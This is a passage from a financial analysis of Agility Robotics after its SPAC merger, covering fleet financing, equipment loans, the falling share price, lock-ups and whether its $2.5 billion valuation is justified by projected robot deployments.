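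The strain is greatest nine months after the first robot starts work. By then Agility has paid for the parts of all 1,000 robots, but only 750 are working and they have been there for an average of four and a half months. They have brought in about $24.5 million in rent after service costs, and $7.5 million in fees after deployment costs:

$150 million − $24.5 million − $7.5 million = $118 million

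Agility could pay for the fleet from its current cash, but this would use almost a third of it while the company kept spending $172 million a year on everything else. The fleet would take about 25 months to earn back its cost. A customer that paid late, or took delivery late after Agility had bought the parts, would further strain the company's cash.

Once all 1,000 robots were working, they would bring in $87 million a year after service costs, half of what Agility now spends. Agility would need about 2,000 rented robots to cover its current spending, not counting the cost of building more. So even if the customer takes every robot in the $300 million order, Agility will still need another large customer or more money from investors.

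Borrowing would greatly reduce the amount of its own money Agility needs to build robots. Sankar assumes that a lender would advance 80% of the parts cost, or $120,000 per robot, for three years at 12% interest. Agility would then need about $30 million of its own money for the parts of 1,000 robots, instead of $150 million. Repayments would be $3,986 a month per robot, leaving Agility $3,264 of each robot's monthly rent after service costs. Several American firms lend against equipment that startups rent out, but according to Sankar, Agility has never used such a loan.

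Agility could not have borrowed on good terms while its auditor doubted its survival. The new cash makes a loan more realistic, though a lender would still have to value robots that have no second-hand market. A loan would also make the big order's cancellation terms more important, because if the customer could return all 1,000 robots after a year, Agility would still owe about $85 million on them and have no rent to repay it with.

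### The share price since 5 November

The SPAC's shares rose 23% to close at $12.77 on the day it announced the merger, and Simply Wall St recorded a high of $19.69 that summer. They closed at $11.51 on 5 November, their first day under Agility's name. FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc* listed them at $6.94 on the afternoon of 18 November, about 40% lower. At that price, the 242.1 million shares were worth about $1.7 billion.

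Shareholders who redeemed at $10.29 were $3.35 a share better off than those who kept their shares. Foxconn and the others who paid $10 a share had a paper loss of almost a third.

The price may be a poor measure of what most shareholders think Agility is worth, because a few sellers can move it a long way in such a small market. Only about 16 million of the SPAC's public shares remained after the redemptions, less than 7% of the total. FinancialContent gives an average daily volume of 3.9 million shares, equal to about a quarter of those remaining public shares.

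More shares will reach the market. Investors in a PIPE usually have to wait until the company registers their shares for resale, which here would add 20.1 million shares. Agility's pre-merger shareholders own most of the company, and shareholders in their position usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. Lock-ups in SPAC mergers often last 180 days, and one of that length would end on 3 May 2027. The share price could fall again around that date even if the business is doing well. Early access to Digit 5 is due to begin in the same half-year, so buyers may have little evidence about the robot by then.

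A low share price also makes raising money more expensive. To raise $100 million, Agility would have to issue 10 million shares at $10 each, or 14.4 million at $6.94. The SPAC's public warrants could bring in up to $48 million, but nobody will use them to buy shares at $11.50 while the market price is so much lower.

### Whether Agility is worth $2.5 billion

Crowe calculates that the agreed value was about 1,400 times Agility's 2025 revenue. A multiple of revenue is not very useful for a company that has barely begun to sell its main product, so supporters compare Agility with its rivals instead. ION Analytics puts Figure AI at $39 billion and Apptronik at more than $5 billion; both are private American companies. Agility looks cheap beside them, especially since it already has paying customers. *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026)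 also reports a pipeline of more than 30 potential customers. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen saw room for the shares to rise by about 160%, according to finanzen.net's *Der Humanoiden-Pionier arbeitet längst im Lager* (2026). From $6.94, that would take them to about $18.

The stock listing of Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, gives some support to this view. Unitree listed in Shanghai in August 2026, raised about $905 million and closed its first day up 460%, so investors were clearly willing to pay a lot for a humanoid company that month. But it listed on a different exchange with different investors, and its first-day price reflects demand for the shares more than the company's future earnings. Cheap Chinese robots are also a threat to Agility, but 凤凰网 points out that the S-4 names no Chinese company among Agility's competitors.

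The private valuations are also weak evidence, because a small group of investors sets them in a funding round and nobody can bet against them. Investor Scott Stevens told ION Analytics that he considers Agility slightly weaker than Figure and Apptronik in deployments, technology and capital, so he would expect Agility to be valued at a discount anyway.

A better test is how many robots Agility must have at work to justify the price. Suppose it reaches the S-4's projection of 7,000 Digit 5s in 2030, rents them all out at today's rental rate, and cuts the cost of parts to $75,000 per robot.

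- Each robot brings in $102,000 a year. After $15,000 for service and $15,000 for a fifth of its parts, $72,000 is left, or $504 million for the fleet.
- Research, sales and management cost $200 million a year, compared with $137 million in 2025. After tax at 25%, the profit is $228 million.
- If investors pay 20 times that profit, the company is worth about $4.6 billion in 2030.
- An investor who wants a return of 20% a year for taking the risk would pay about $2.2 billion for it today.

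So $2.5 billion is defensible for someone who expects Agility to meet its 2030 projection. But the value falls much faster than the number of robots, because the $200 million of overheads stays the same. With 3,500 robots, the same calculation gives less than $400 million. The calculation also leaves out the new shares Agility would probably have to issue to pay for the fleet, which would reduce each existing shareholder's stake.

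The original price was too high for a company with Agility's record, and the lower one would still take a lot to justify. On these assumptions, Agility would need about 6,000 robots at work in 2030 to be worth $6.94 a share, and it had built about ten Digit 5s by this autumn.
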